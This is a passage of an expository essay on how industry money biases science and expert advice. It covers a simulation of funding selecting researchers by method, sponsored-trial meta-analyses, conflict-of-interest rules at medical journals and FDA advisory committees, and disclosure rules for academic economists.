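The company then pays for *F* extra trials a round for every researcher whose method overestimates the drug's success rate by more than *T*. In the main simulations *T* is 0.03, so researchers qualify if their method puts the rate above 0.48. Some of them still find the drug slightly worse than nothing, but the company supports them because their method makes it look better than it is.

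Suppose a field has only two researchers who could train a newcomer, and each runs 75 trials a round, so each has a 50 percent chance of passing on her method. If the company pays for 100 more trials by one of them, she runs 175 of the 250 trials and her chance rises to 70 percent. In the full community of 20, a researcher with average output has about a 5 percent chance of training the replacement when a colleague leaves. The extra 100 trials more than double that, to between 11 and 12 percent. In the meantime, her results also influence her colleagues more because she produces more of them.

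Holman and Bruner ran the simulation with *F* at 0, 20 and 100. Diversity of method made the community less reliable even without industry money, and at moderate levels many runs ended with everybody choosing the drug. Small amounts of funding made the right answer significantly less likely, and larger amounts made it less likely still. When all the researchers used the same method, funding had no selective effect, because that method put the drug at 0.45 and the company could only pick researchers whose method put it at 0.48 or higher.

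The simulation also shows that selection can itself change experts' views, which it did not do in the frying pan example. The money never changes how a funded researcher reasons, but it does change what her colleagues across the field believe, including some who never receive industry money, because they learn rationally from a literature that the company has tilted.

Companies can add to the effect by publicising the results they like. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) describes a feedback between the two strategies. Funding favourable methods produces more favourable papers, which gives a company more genuine research to show policy makers. This can work without anyone using a bad method, as long as some scientists study questions whose answers happen to help the company.

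### Why public grants can make it worse

Holman and Bruner tested whether public funding would counter industry's influence by adding to their model an agency like the US National Science Foundation, which gives grants to productive researchers. The community became less reliable under the first rule they tried, in which the agency supported anyone who ran more than 75 trials a round, whoever paid for them.

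Researchers' own output is spread evenly between 50 and 100 trials, so half of them reach the agency's threshold of 75 unaided. If the company pays for 20 extra trials, a researcher needs only 55 of her own, and 90 percent of the researchers it sponsors will pass. The agency therefore mostly reinforces the company's choices, though it believes it is rewarding merit. Under the second rule, the agency doesn't count industry-funded trials, and the community becomes considerably more reliable.

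Something like the first rule may have been at work in cardiology, where many of the industry-funded researchers also held grants from the National Institutes of Health. Holman and Bruner admit that scientists might object to an agency that ignored some of their work. The rule could also be unfair to good researchers in fields where only companies can afford the equipment, since the agency might ignore their best work.

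The usual advice to scientists who take industry money would not have helped much either. It typically recommends several sources of funding, freedom to publish, protection for whistleblowers and independent oversight. Holman and Bruner point out that in cardiology, dissenters came to the conferences, the FDA oversaw the process and there was "no whistle to be blown". Each scientist was defending a credible position in a real dispute about method.

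Industry scientists often resent the suggestion that their work is suspect. Holman and Bruner quote three who call the distrust "completely irrational", because people in companies and universities have the same training and often the same mentors. A critic worried about selection can accept those similarities and discuss bias in a field without accusing anyone in it, because funding can bias a field by favoring some scientists over others without changing their views. For the same reason, a scientist's sincere assurance that funding has not changed her views is no evidence that the field is balanced.

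### What the model leaves out

Frey and Seselja (2018), in *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, argue that we can learn nothing reliable about real science from simulations as simplified as those in this literature, and that such simulations are of little use even as accounts of how something could have happened. They want modellers to check first whether the results hold when the assumptions change. Holman and Bruner found similar results in densely and sparsely connected communities, but kept most of their other assumptions fixed.

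The simulation works better as a counterexample, and an essay on idealised models in the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* treats it as one. One consistent case of bias without corruption is enough to refute the claim that industry money can bias science only by corrupting researchers. The simulation cannot show how much of the bias in cardiology, or any other field, came from selection.

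The model also omits things that could make a real field either less or more biased. Its researchers never change their method, as Winkle did, and can't run a trial like CAST to show which method was right. Real fields can therefore recover in ways the simulated one cannot. Holman and Bruner also leave out unpublished results, duplicate papers and personal loyalty to a sponsor, all of which could make a real field more biased. In the model, industry money only buys more trials of two existing treatments. It never pays for a new and better drug, so the model can't show whether a field would be better off without industry funding.

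A drug company can learn a good deal about researchers' methods from published papers, so the assumption that it knows everybody's method is less unrealistic than it may look.

### What sponsored studies find

Many studies have measured how often sponsored research favours the sponsor. Cochrane's 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate for the first figure and low for the second.

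The reviewers also checked whether sponsored trials were worse run, and mostly found no difference. Sponsored trials were better at blinding, or keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. But the standard checks cover how well researchers carry out a trial, not whether they measure the right outcome, so a flawless trial of encainide that counted extra heartbeats could have passed them all. The reviewers also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often. A choice of method can't easily explain that mismatch. It looks more like influence on how the authors, or the company's writers, presented the findings, though a company might also pick authors who are optimistic by temperament.

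Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, who also ran an experiment on public trust, combined 53 articles on medical research. They summarise the result by saying that sponsored studies are 1.4 times more likely to favour the sponsor, but the figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If half of unsponsored studies are favourable, it implies that about 58 percent of sponsored ones are. The gap depends heavily on the type of study:

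| Type of study | Odds ratio | Favourable sponsored studies, if half of unsponsored ones are favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | 1.26 | 56% |
| Reviews of meta-analyses | 1.37 | 58% |
| Studies of cost-effectiveness | 2.09 | 68% |
| Observational studies | 22.4 | 96% |
| All types combined | 1.39 | 58% |

In an observational study, researchers compare people who happened to take a drug with people who didn't, and they have to decide whom to compare and what to adjust for. Researchers running randomised trials have fewer of these decisions to make, and Barrios and colleagues suggest that registering the plan in advance limits them further. Holman and Bruner's model would predict this pattern, since a company can choose researchers by their methods only where methods differ. But influence would produce the same pattern, because a researcher who wants to please a sponsor has more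 room to do so when there are more choices to make. Barrios and colleagues also treat a company's funding of a study and an author's personal stake in the drug as equivalent, so readers can't separate the two in their figures.

Part of the gap may exist because companies test better drugs, which would fit neither explanation. To account for this, Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials of the same psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth funded, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across all the antidepressants and antipsychotics in the study, a drug looked 49 percent more effective when its own maker sponsored the trial.

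Most of the 49 percent gap arose because trials in which the sponsor's drug did badly were less likely to be published. The gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance, although other norms were changing at the same time. Differences in dose, length of trial and type of patient didn't explain the gap. Oostrom found that companies also test more effective drugs and choose weaker drugs to compare them with, but these choices don't explain the gap either, because it is between trials that compared the same drugs. So a company can bias the literature on a drug by choosing which results to publish, without choosing among scientists or persuading any of them.

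Closer comparisons may also show smaller differences. Researchers building COMFIT, a large database of trials, compare commercially funded trials with similar ones on the same question. In an abstract for the Peer Review Congress, they report a preliminary difference of about 10 percent in estimated treatment effects.

We can tell from these figures that sponsored research tends to favour the sponsor, but not whether the scientists favoured the sponsor before they were paid, because the figures describe individual studies rather than careers. The best evidence that money changes behaviour is still Zezza and Bachhuber's study of opioid prescribing. An equivalent test for research would involve following scientists from before their first industry grant, along with colleagues who used the same methods but never received one, and checking whether the two groups' methods or conclusions diverged.

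## Did medicine run short of experts without industry ties?

A doctor who distrusts sponsored research needs it reviewed by someone with no stake in the drug. In 2002 the editors of the New England Journal of Medicine said they could not find enough such people. Two former editors of the journal said they had nearly always found them. If the 2002 editors were right, drug companies had left medicine with too few independent experts.

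### The New England Journal's rule

Arnold Relman, editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, introduced the first conflict-of-interest policy at a major medical journal in 1984, according to *Justifying conflicts of interest in medical journals* (Steinbrook, Kassirer and Angell, 2015). The policy required authors of research papers to disclose their ties to health companies. In 1990 he barred people from writing editorials or review articles, which sum up the research on a treatment, if they had a financial interest in a company whose product the article discussed or in a competitor. A research paper at least presents data, but a review depends on its author's judgement about which studies to cite and how to interpret them.

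In February 2000 the journal's editors admitted that 19 of about 40 drug reviews published since 1997 had broken its rule, as Los Angeles Times' *Top Medical Journal Admits 19 Lapses of Ethics Policy* reported. The authors had told the editors about their company funding, and the editors had let them write anyway. One of these authors, the dermatologist Vera Price, reviewed hair-loss treatments favourably. The makers of two of those treatments gave her laboratory $1.7 million between 1994 and 1999. She signed the journal's form denying such ties, apparently because the editor of the drug reviews had signalled that she could. Marcia Angell, the editor in chief by then, blamed carelessness and kept the rule.

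Her successor, Jeffrey Drazen, narrowed it in 2002 to "significant" interests. NASW's *Medical Journal Eases Conflict of Interest Rules* (2002), an Associated Press story reprinted by the US science writers' association, reports that payments of up to $10,000 a year no longer disqualified an author. Stock, options and patents of any value still did, as did major research funding from a relevant company in the previous two years. Drazen said that in two years as editor he had managed to publish only one review of a new drug. He argued that the people who know about new treatments are the researchers who developed them, partly with industry money. Catherine DeAngelis, who edited the Journal of the American Medical Association, agreed that the best people in any field usually have some tie.

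Jerome Kassirer, who edited the New England Journal of Medicine for most of the 1990s, was surprised. Tufts Journal's *Dearth of authors* quotes him as saying that academic medicine has enough experts to supply a first-class author without a conflict of interest almost every time. In *What the New England Journal of Medicine did*, Kassirer (2011) recalled that editors sometimes had to go far down their list of candidates, but never had to settle for someone who lacked the expertise. He also thought that writers who weren't too close to the research often brought a fresh view.

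The 19 breaches weaken Kassirer's account. He was in charge until 1999, so the search may have seemed easy partly because the journal was not applying the rule. Drazen took over after the scandal, when the editors had promised to enforce the rule, which may be why he found the search so much harder. But his new rule doesn't quite fit his complaint. All 19 reviews had broken the old rule because of major research support, which the new rule also prohibited if it was recent. The new rule mainly readmitted specialists who took modest fees for lectures and advice, and many of them could have given up the fees.

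Kenneth Rothman, who edited the journal *Epidemiology*, objected more broadly that the 1990 policy would have stopped Thomas Edison from writing an editorial about the future of electricity. The example supports both sides, because Edison knew more about electricity than almost anyone but also campaigned against the alternating current that his competitors sold.

### The BMJ's opposite choice

The BMJ tightened its rules instead. In *Medical journals and industry ties*, Chew, Brizzell and colleagues (2014) announced that from 2015 experts without financial ties to industry would write its editorials and clinical education articles. The journal asked authors about ties in the previous three years and the coming one. The editors expected difficulty finding such authors in obesity medicine, genetics and rheumatology, and said they would rather go without articles on a few topics. They noted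 that *American Family Physician* had refused authors with industry ties for more than two decades.

In a note reposted by Baby Milk Action, the editors of The BMJ called their early experience with the ban positive, despite fears that it would prove impossible. But only two of the three education articles in that week's issue had authors with no company links. A form for authors from The BMJ (2016) shows that the ban still exempted articles on therapeutics in March of that year, though the editors hoped to include them by December. Drazen had also struggled most with articles on treatments.

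### What would count as a shortage?

An editor can struggle to find an author even if plenty of independent experts exist. If half of the suitable authors have ties and the editor asks them in random order, the editor will have to ask two on average to find one without ties, and if nine in ten have ties, ten. In practice the search takes longer, because editors start with the best-known names, whom companies also want. The BMJ's editors said they were tracking how many people they had to approach for each article, which is much better evidence than an editor's memory.

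Medicine doesn't seem to have run out of independent experts, judging by figures on how common industry ties were. The University of Toronto's *Financial ties of medical journal editors should be disclosed* (2017) reports that about half the editors of 52 prestigious US medical journals received company payments in 2014. That figure is a useful guide to the senior ranks of academic medicine, but it is old and counts any payment, however small. Total sums are less informative because they don't show how many specialists took nothing. The government published records of $3.7 billion in transfers to doctors and teaching hospitals for the last five months of 2013 under the Sunshine Act, which made companies report such payments.

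Depletion also implies a decline over time, and nobody in the New England Journal dispute offered a count of experts without industry ties in 1990 to compare with one from 2002. Sheldon Krimsky, who studied conflicts of interest at Tufts University, disliked the new policy but believed Drazen about the shortage, and took it as a sign of how far industry money had spread.

The dispute also depended on what a reviewer needs to know. The only doctors with much experience of a new drug may be those who ran the company's trials. *Revisiting the commercial-academic interface in medical journals*, a BMJ editorial, argues that these doctors should not review the drug, because producing evidence and appraising it are separate jobs. A statistician or a specialist in a neighbouring field can often judge a trial well. But experience with patients can matter, as it did when Roger Winkle recognised the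 danger of encainide in his company-funded research.

### The FDA's advisory committees

The FDA faces the same problem when it asks outside specialists whether to approve a drug, because the agency and the drug companies want the same people. *Conflicted scientists* (McComas and colleagues, 2005) calls this recruiting problem a "shared pool" dilemma. The FDA's advisory committees have about ten standing members each, and temporary members join for particular meetings. Their votes don't bind the agency, but *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) found that the agency followed most of them between 2010 and 2021. It also found that the agency consulted its committees less often over that period.

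Before each meeting, members of FDA advisory committees report any investments, contracts and grants related to the topic. Federal law excludes anyone with a financial interest in the outcome unless the FDA grants a waiver, for example because its need for the person's expertise outweighs the conflict. *GAO's FDA Advisory Committees (2008)*, a report by Congress's audit office, examined 83 meetings from 2004 and 2006. About 16 percent of the participants had a waiver or a similar permission. A 2007 law limited the number of waivers.

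Researchers have disagreed about whether ties affect votes. Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, found a weak link between some kinds of tie and votes for a drug. Removing the members with conflicts would not have changed the result at any of the 76 meetings they analysed. The FDA objected that they had counted every vote for a drug as a vote for industry, even when the member's money came from a competitor. Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues (2009) extended the data to early 2008 in a study for the agency, *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings*, and found no evidence that members favoured their own financial interests.

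Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, used 15 years of votes by 1,379 members and separated those with ties only to the drug's maker from those who also had ties to its competitors:

| Member's ties | Odds ratio for voting the maker's way | Share voting its way, if half of members without ties do |
|---|---|---|
| Maker and competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | 54% |
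| Maker only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Maker only, on its advisory board | 4.97 | 83% |

The last figure may reflect selection as much as influence. The effects of ties to several companies may cancel out, or the specialists whom every company wants may be better judges. *Experts and Financial Ties (2016)* addresses the second possibility by trying to estimate each member's skill separately from bias.

Defenders of the committees point to their decisions. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) reports on research which concluded that conflicts had little practical effect on those decisions. That is plausible, since one or two votes rarely decide a meeting. But a respected specialist with ties can also persuade colleagues who have none, and recounting the votes without that specialist would not reveal this influence.

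### Payments after the vote

The FDA's rules don't cover money that advisers receive after they vote. Science (2018) traced company payments from 2013 to 2016 to 107 doctors who had voted on 28 drugs that the agency approved. Forty received more than $10,000 in personal payments or research support from the makers of those drugs or from competitors, and seven received more than $1 million. The cardiologist Jonathan Halperin voted on the blood thinner Brilinta in 2010, and companies in that market later paid or reimbursed him more than $200,000. Halperin said that expected payments had not influenced his vote, though he agreed that expecting payments could bias people.

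The investigation doesn't show that companies were rewarding votes. It covered only approved drugs, so it could not compare these doctors with advisers on drugs that the FDA rejected, and companies had other reasons to hire leading cardiologists. But it also found a weakness in the FDA's screening. Of the 17 doctors who received the most, 11 had disclosed in journal articles that competing companies supported them around the time of their FDA service, yet the FDA had not publicly noted these ties or issued waivers for them.

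### FDA policy in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced limits on employees of regulated companies serving on the agency's advisory committees. He allowed exceptions where the law requires such a member or where nobody else has the expertise. The effect was probably small. pharmaphorum's *New FDA head says no more pharma on advisory committees* pointed out that a 1997 law requires most of the industry members, and that they don't vote.

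Makary also promised patients and caregivers a larger role, but they can have industry ties too. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38 percent of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took drug company money. At 11 percent, the group's donors included the company whose drug was under review. The FDA can authorise members to take part despite ties that might only make them look biased. It has done so at 27 percent of meetings and has never published these authorisations.

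In 2026 a dispute arose over a different kind of stake when the FDA convened a panel on peptides, a group of unapproved drugs popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (Perrone, 2026) reported that some panel members promoted the drugs, and RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest. According to *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026), the panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides in July, despite a lack of good evidence that they work or are safe.

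At the end of September, the FDA began a nationwide search for scientists and consumer representatives to fill committee vacancies (FDA, 2026). The agency has no permanent commissioner to oversee the search. Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*, reports that some analysts don't expect one before President Trump's term ends.

### Absent, or hard to find?

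The FDA once paid consultants to find out whether it could replace its conflicted advisers. In *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees*, Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta (2007) scored 124 members on their publications, citations and years of experience. Members with conflict-of-interest waivers averaged 0.40 on the resulting index, and those without averaged 0.31. This supports the claim that companies seek out the best people. But company funding helps researchers publish more, as in Holman and Bruner's model, so it may have raised some of the scores.

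The consultants then looked for replacements for 17 members with waivers. They found 70 people who scored at least as high as the average member with a waiver, or about four for each seat. That is encouraging, but many would probably have needed waivers too, and the consultants did not ask any of them whether they would serve, so nobody knew how many would have agreed. The consultants called a committee without conflicts "speculative" and warned of extra cost and delay. Several public interest groups reanalysed the data and told the FDA that it could easily find qualified people, according to FDAnews' *FDA Can Find Unconflicted Advisory Committee Members, Groups Say* (2007).

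The FDA had not searched very widely either. Its officials thought word of mouth worked best, but it tends to turn up people the existing members already know. The audit office suggested looking to retired experts, universities, and specialists in statistics and epidemiology. Former members also mentioned obstacles unrelated to industry, such as the time involved, the financial paperwork and bad publicity.

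Later experience suggests that stricter rules were workable. Hayes and Prasad report in *Financial Conflicts of Interest at FDA Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* that members of the cancer drugs committee have rarely declared a conflict since 2007. Some of that improvement may be superficial, because members can fail to report ties or let them lapse before they serve. Hayes and Prasad cite an analysis of 385 meetings, 27 percent of which had a voting member with a past tie. Europe's drug regulator is stricter than the FDA. It bars advisers with current ties to a company whose drug is under review, and excludes or restricts those with recent ties.

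Independent experts in medicine therefore seem to have been hard to find more often than they were missing altogether. Editors and officials had to search longer, look beyond the famous names and sometimes do without an article. The main exception is the newest drugs, because if a company has paid for all the trials, almost everyone with experience of the drug will have worked for that company. An editor who insists on that experience may find nobody independent. Publicly funded trials can solve this where wider recruitment can't, because they let doctors gain the experience without taking the company's money.

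## What did academic economists leave undisclosed, and what changed in 2012?

Prominent academic economists who advised the public on financial reform after the 2008 crash rarely mentioned that they worked for banks and investment firms. The *New England Journal of Medicine* had required authors to declare such ties since 1984, but economics had no code of ethics. The American Economic Association (AEA), the profession's main body in the United States, adopted detailed disclosure rules only in 2012, after a documentary and a petition had embarrassed its members.

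### Iceland and *Inside Job*

In March 2006 investors became alarmed about Iceland's fast-growing banks, and the cost of insuring against an Icelandic default jumped, as the economist Tryggvi Herbertsson recalled in an article on mbl.is. Two months later he and Frederic Mishkin of Columbia University published *Financial Stability in Iceland*, which concluded that the likelihood of a financial meltdown was "very low" (quoted in CNN Money, 2011). The Iceland Chamber of Commerce paid Mishkin $124,000 for his work on it.

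Richard Portes of London Business School co-wrote another favourable report for the chamber in 2007. In March 2008 Iceland's prime minister cited Mishkin and Portes as confirmation that the banks were sound, according to Wade and Sigurgeirsdottir's *Lessons from Iceland*. The three big banks failed that October. For a time, Mishkin's CV listed his report as "Financial Instability in Iceland".

*The Icelandic Banking Collapse* notes that Robert Wade and other outsiders had warned about the banks in the *Financial Times* and in lectures in Iceland. In a later paper, Baldursson and Portes disclosed that the chamber had paid Portes for the 2007 report but had not paid Baldursson, his co-author, so a fee can't fully explain the mistake they both made.

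Charles Ferguson featured Mishkin, Portes and several other professors in *Inside Job*, his Oscar-winning documentary about the crisis. He listed their earnings in *Larry Summers and the Subversion of Economics*, an October 2010 article for The Chronicle of Higher Education. Martin Feldstein of Harvard had received more than $6 million as a director of the insurer AIG, which nearly collapsed because of its derivatives deals. Glenn Hubbard of Columbia earned $250,000 a year as a director of Metropolitan Life. In 2004, he and Goldman Sachs's chief economist wrote a paper that praised derivatives for making markets more stable.

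Ferguson argued that money, and not only ideology, had turned economists into supporters of the financial industry. His main target, Larry Summers, is an awkward example because he pushed for deregulation at the US Treasury in the 1990s, before he earned more than $20 million from financial firms between 2001 and his return to government in 2009. George Leef, in the National Association of Scholars' *The Next Michael Moore*, called it a "hatchet job" to suggest that self-interest had driven Summers's decisions in office. Summers had also disclosed his income, presumably because government rules required it, while most of his colleagues outside government had no such rules to follow.

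### Nineteen economists

In *Dangerous interconnectedness*, Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein (2012) tried to measure how common such ties were and how often economists mentioned them. They chose 19 prominent academics from two groups that had published proposals for financial reform, the Squam Lake Working Group and the Financial Reform Task Force. They searched CVs, company press releases and news archives for links to private financial firms, and read the economists' papers, articles, interviews and testimony.

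Fifteen of the 19 economists had worked for such firms. Nine sat on boards, six were consultants, and three held senior posts at firms they had co-founded. There were probably more consultants, because the search could find consulting work only if the economist or the company had mentioned it.

| | 2005–2009 | January–April 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists with private financial ties | 15 of 19 | 14 of 19 |
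| Never disclosed them in academic papers | 13 of 15 | 3 of 11 |
| Never disclosed them in the media or testimony | 8 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

(The last two rows count only economists with ties who published or appeared in that period.)

In the first period, the 15 economists together disclosed a tie in only 3 of 143 academic papers and 21 of 140 articles, interviews and testimonies. One economist, who had co-founded a financial firm, accounted for 16 of those 21.

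Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein didn't check whether each piece touched on the business of its author's firm, so some of the nondisclosure was probably harmless. Their sample was also small and deliberately elite. But Reuters found a similar pattern in 96 testimonies that 82 academics gave to two congressional committees between late 2008 and early 2010, while Congress was rewriting the rules for banks. In almost a third of them, the academics left out their financial ties.

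By early 2011 the economists were disclosing more, though the increase in their published work came largely from a few pieces. Ten of the 19, all from the Squam Lake group, had posted disclosure statements on their websites. On average they disclosed ties in 28 percent of their academic papers, but only 3 percent if one joint Squam Lake paper on money market funds is excluded. That paper listed the kinds of firm its authors worked for and referred readers to their websites for details. It also explained that Kenneth French had taken no part in the deliberations because he was involved with a firm that sponsored such a fund. The average for media pieces was 44 percent, but it covers only four economists, who disclosed ties in 4 of 15 pieces.

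### The petition and the AEA's rules

Epstein and Carrick-Hagenbarth also drafted an open letter to the AEA, which Kwak reproduces in full in *Disclosure Rules for Economists*. They asked for a code like the American Sociological Association's, under which economists would disclose relevant ties in speeches and public writing as well as in academic papers. They pointed out that universities' existing conflict-of-interest policies mainly protected the university's interests, not the public's. They also argued that listing paid posts on a CV was not enough, because the public can't be expected to look up every expert's CV.

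About 300 economists signed, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly. Summers told Epstein that he favoured more disclosure but would not sign, because he didn't think the AEA was the right body to enforce a code. The AEA had rebuffed earlier calls for one. This time it set up a committee, and on 5 January 2012 the American Economic Association (2012) announced new disclosure rules for its journals, which took effect that July. Authors who submit a paper must state:

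1. who paid for the research, or that nobody did;
2. each "interested party" that has given them at least $10,000 in the past three years, counting consulting fees, retainers, grants and help in kind, such as access to data;
3. any position as an officer, director or board member of an organisation with a stake in the subject, paid or unpaid;
4. the same information about close relatives and partners;
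5. whether anybody else had the right to review the paper before it circulated.

An interested party is any person, group or organisation with a financial, ideological or political stake related to the article. Under the American Economic Association's *Disclosure Examples*, an author writing about tax rates should disclose money from a foundation with a pro-market ideology, even if the foundation paid for different research. The author doesn't have to disclose religious beliefs, because the policy is about material gain.

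If a confidentiality agreement covers a payment, the author must disclose that the agreement exists and whatever else it allows. The clause on review applies even when a company only wants to check that a paper doesn't leak its confidential data. In 2012 the clause on positions covered non-profits only if they were advocacy groups, but the American Economic Association's *Disclosure Policy* now covers any relevant non-profit.

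The clause on payments has gaps. The threshold applies to each payer separately so, read literally, it would let an economist take $9,000 from each of ten banks and declare nothing. Authors have to name the payer but not the amount. Someone who left an oil company ten years ago doesn't have to mention that job in a paper on the environment, although the AEA recommends doing so. In doubtful cases, it suggests that authors ask themselves whether they would be embarrassed if a journalist or colleague later found out what they had left out.

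A more serious limitation is that the rules bind authors only in the AEA's own journals. The association "urges" economists to follow them in other journals, op-eds, broadcasts and testimony. The rules therefore wouldn't have covered most of what caused the scandal. Mishkin wrote his report for a chamber of commerce, and the rules wouldn't have required disclosure in any of the 140 media pieces and testimonies that Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein examined.

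Enforcement is mild. If authors fail to disclose something relevant, the journal may reverse its decision to accept the paper. If the omission is discovered after publication, the journal can post a note about it. The AEA's executive committee decides on any further action, but it can't revoke a licence, because economists don't need one. Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein thought a code could still work through peer pressure, since the publicity around *Inside Job* had already prompted economists to post disclosure statements that no rule required.

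### The record since 2012

The Western Economic Association's *Disclosure Policy* for its journals uses almost the same wording as the AEA's, and agricultural economists also adopted similar rules.

Authors now disclose many ties. Barrios and colleagues analysed the disclosures for every article published between 2019 and 2023 in the *American Economic Review*, the AEA's best-known journal, and the *RAND Journal of Economics*, which the AEA doesn't run. They classed 39 percent of *American Economic Review* articles and 29 percent of *RAND Journal* articles as potentially conflicted, most often because the authors relied on data whose owner could refuse access or had worked for an organisation with an interest in the research. The researchers checked political appointments and donations against outside records but otherwise relied on what authors had disclosed, so these figures don't measure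 concealment. They also can't show whether ties have become more common, since there is no matching count from before 2012.

Barrios and colleagues also surveyed economists, mainly to test how ties affect trust in research, and only 2 percent thought that academic economists disclosed their conflicts appropriately. The response rate was 18 percent among leading economists and 8 percent among the rest. People who worry about conflicts may be more willing to respond, but the researchers looked for signs of this bias and found none. They conclude that stricter enforcement would help but would not be enough, because the economist who takes the money or the data benefits while the whole profession becomes less trusted.

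Kate Conlow's 2024 legal review, *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Academic Economists in Law and Policymaking*, calls economics an outlier among the disciplines that advise government. Her main example is a group of papers about Uber from 2014 to 2017, when governments were deciding whether to regulate the company like a taxi firm. Leaked documents later showed that Uber had paid academics hundreds of thousands of dollars for research. One working paper estimated that Uber had created $6.8 billion in benefits for consumers. Conlow reports that early versions had no disclosure, although one author was an Uber employee and shareholder throughout, and another went from contractor to employee during the writing. A later version mentions a relevant financial relationship and directs readers to a web page for details.

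Journalists repeated findings from the Uber papers without mentioning who had paid for them, and some of the claims reached congressional hearings. A disclosure in a paper does little for people who only hear its headline result. It is less clear whether the results were wrong. Conlow relies heavily on Hubert Horan, a transport specialist who has criticised Uber's research programme. Zingales, who has warned about companies' control of data, found one of the papers Conlow criticises well executed and credible.

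In a 2026 article for ProMarket, Conlow complains that readers of AEA journals have to download a separate file to see the disclosures. The complaint is only partly fair, because the American Economic Review's *Editorial Policy* also asks for a brief summary in the acknowledgements footnote. She acknowledges that the AEA added a code of ethics in the late 2010s, but considers it too weak.

Conlow's argument is stronger for work economists do directly for government. In 2021 the US Department of Agriculture commissioned university economists to study the beef industry, in which four companies control 85 percent of processing. They concluded in a 200-page report that this concentration was not a primary cause of the industry's pricing problems. Conlow says several contributors had ties to the industry. Journal rules don't apply to a report like this, so she wants agencies to screen economists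 for conflicts before hiring them.

### Fees or ideas?

Many economists think their profession missed the 2008 crisis for intellectual reasons, in which case disclosure would have made little difference. Galbraith (2009) quotes Paul Krugman's view that the few who questioned financial markets could make little headway against a "pervasive and, in retrospect, foolish complacency". In Project Syndicate's *Economics in Crisis* (2011), Brad DeLong recounts that when Summers was asked where to turn to understand 2008, he first named three thinkers who had already died. Summers thought economics had forgotten much of what it once knew about panics, and that first-year doctoral courses were part of the problem.

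Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein found nothing that contradicts this. They scored the economists' reform proposals on an index of 25 measures, including raising capital requirements and breaking up large banks. The Squam Lake group scored 28 percent and the Task Force 32 percent. SAFER, a group of progressive economists that Epstein helped coordinate, scored 92 percent, but the index drew partly on SAFER's own proposals.

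Within the two mainstream groups, the 15 economists with ties averaged 11 percent and the other four averaged 12 percent, counting only what each had proposed individually. The highest individual score, 36 percent, belonged to a founder and vice chairman of a financial firm. Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein say their sample is far too small to show whether ties affected economists' views, and they think ideology and self-interest both played a part.

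But money could have influenced the profession's ideas without creating a gap between these economists. Epstein told Princeton Alumni Weekly that a "bankers' club" of economists believes that markets are efficient and regulation does only harm, and that financial firms tend to hire from it. If those economists then become the most prominent in the field, colleagues who never take a fee may learn from them, as in Holman and Bruner's model of selection. Comparing members of the same elite groups would not reveal that effect.

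Some economists dissented. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warned central bankers that pay in the financial industry rewarded dangerous risk-taking. Ferguson recounts that Summers called him a "Luddite". Rajan worked for a public institution, but so did most of his audience, and few of them took up his warning. Fees paid to individuals therefore do little to explain why the whole profession failed. They more plausibly explain particular pieces of work, such as a report on Iceland by a professor who, according to Ferguson, had shown no previous interest in the country.

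### Central banks judging their own policy

Better evidence that an economist's position matters comes from research on quantitative easing (QE), in which a central bank buys large quantities of bonds to stimulate the economy. Economists at central banks and universities have estimated the same effects, so their results are easier to compare than opinions about regulation. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) collected 54 studies covering the United States, the United Kingdom and the euro area.

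The average study found that QE raised economic output by 1.57 percent at its peak. Papers written entirely by central bankers reported an effect about 0.72 percentage points higher than papers written entirely by academics, after adjusting for country, number of authors and their experience. All the central bank papers reported a statistically significant effect on output, compared with half of the academic ones. The gap remained when the researchers looked only at published papers or accounted for the type of model.

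Central bankers who found larger effects also had better careers. An estimate one standard deviation higher was associated with rising an extra half a rank, such as half the step from economist to senior economist. Bank managers are also closely involved in the research. Of 24 central banks that answered a survey, 38 percent said managers always review papers before release, and another 21 percent said they often do.

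Germany's Bundesbank, whose leaders were critical of QE, is a revealing exception. Studies with Bundesbank authors found smaller effects on output than academic studies did, although the statistical evidence for this is weak. However, Fabo and colleagues found no sign that central bankers judged their own bank's programme more favourably than others, though few studies allowed that comparison.

In *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, Martin Weale and Tomasz Wieladek (2023) challenged the size of the main gap by reanalysing the data with methods that give less weight to extreme results. The gap shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. Fabo and colleagues (2023) replied that the extreme results shouldn't count for less, because most came from respectable and influential papers, including an earlier one by Weale and Wieladek. They also compared the two groups at 152 points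 across the range of estimates. Central bankers' estimates were higher at 151 of them, but most of the differences were not significant. The direction of the gap therefore looks more reliable than its size.

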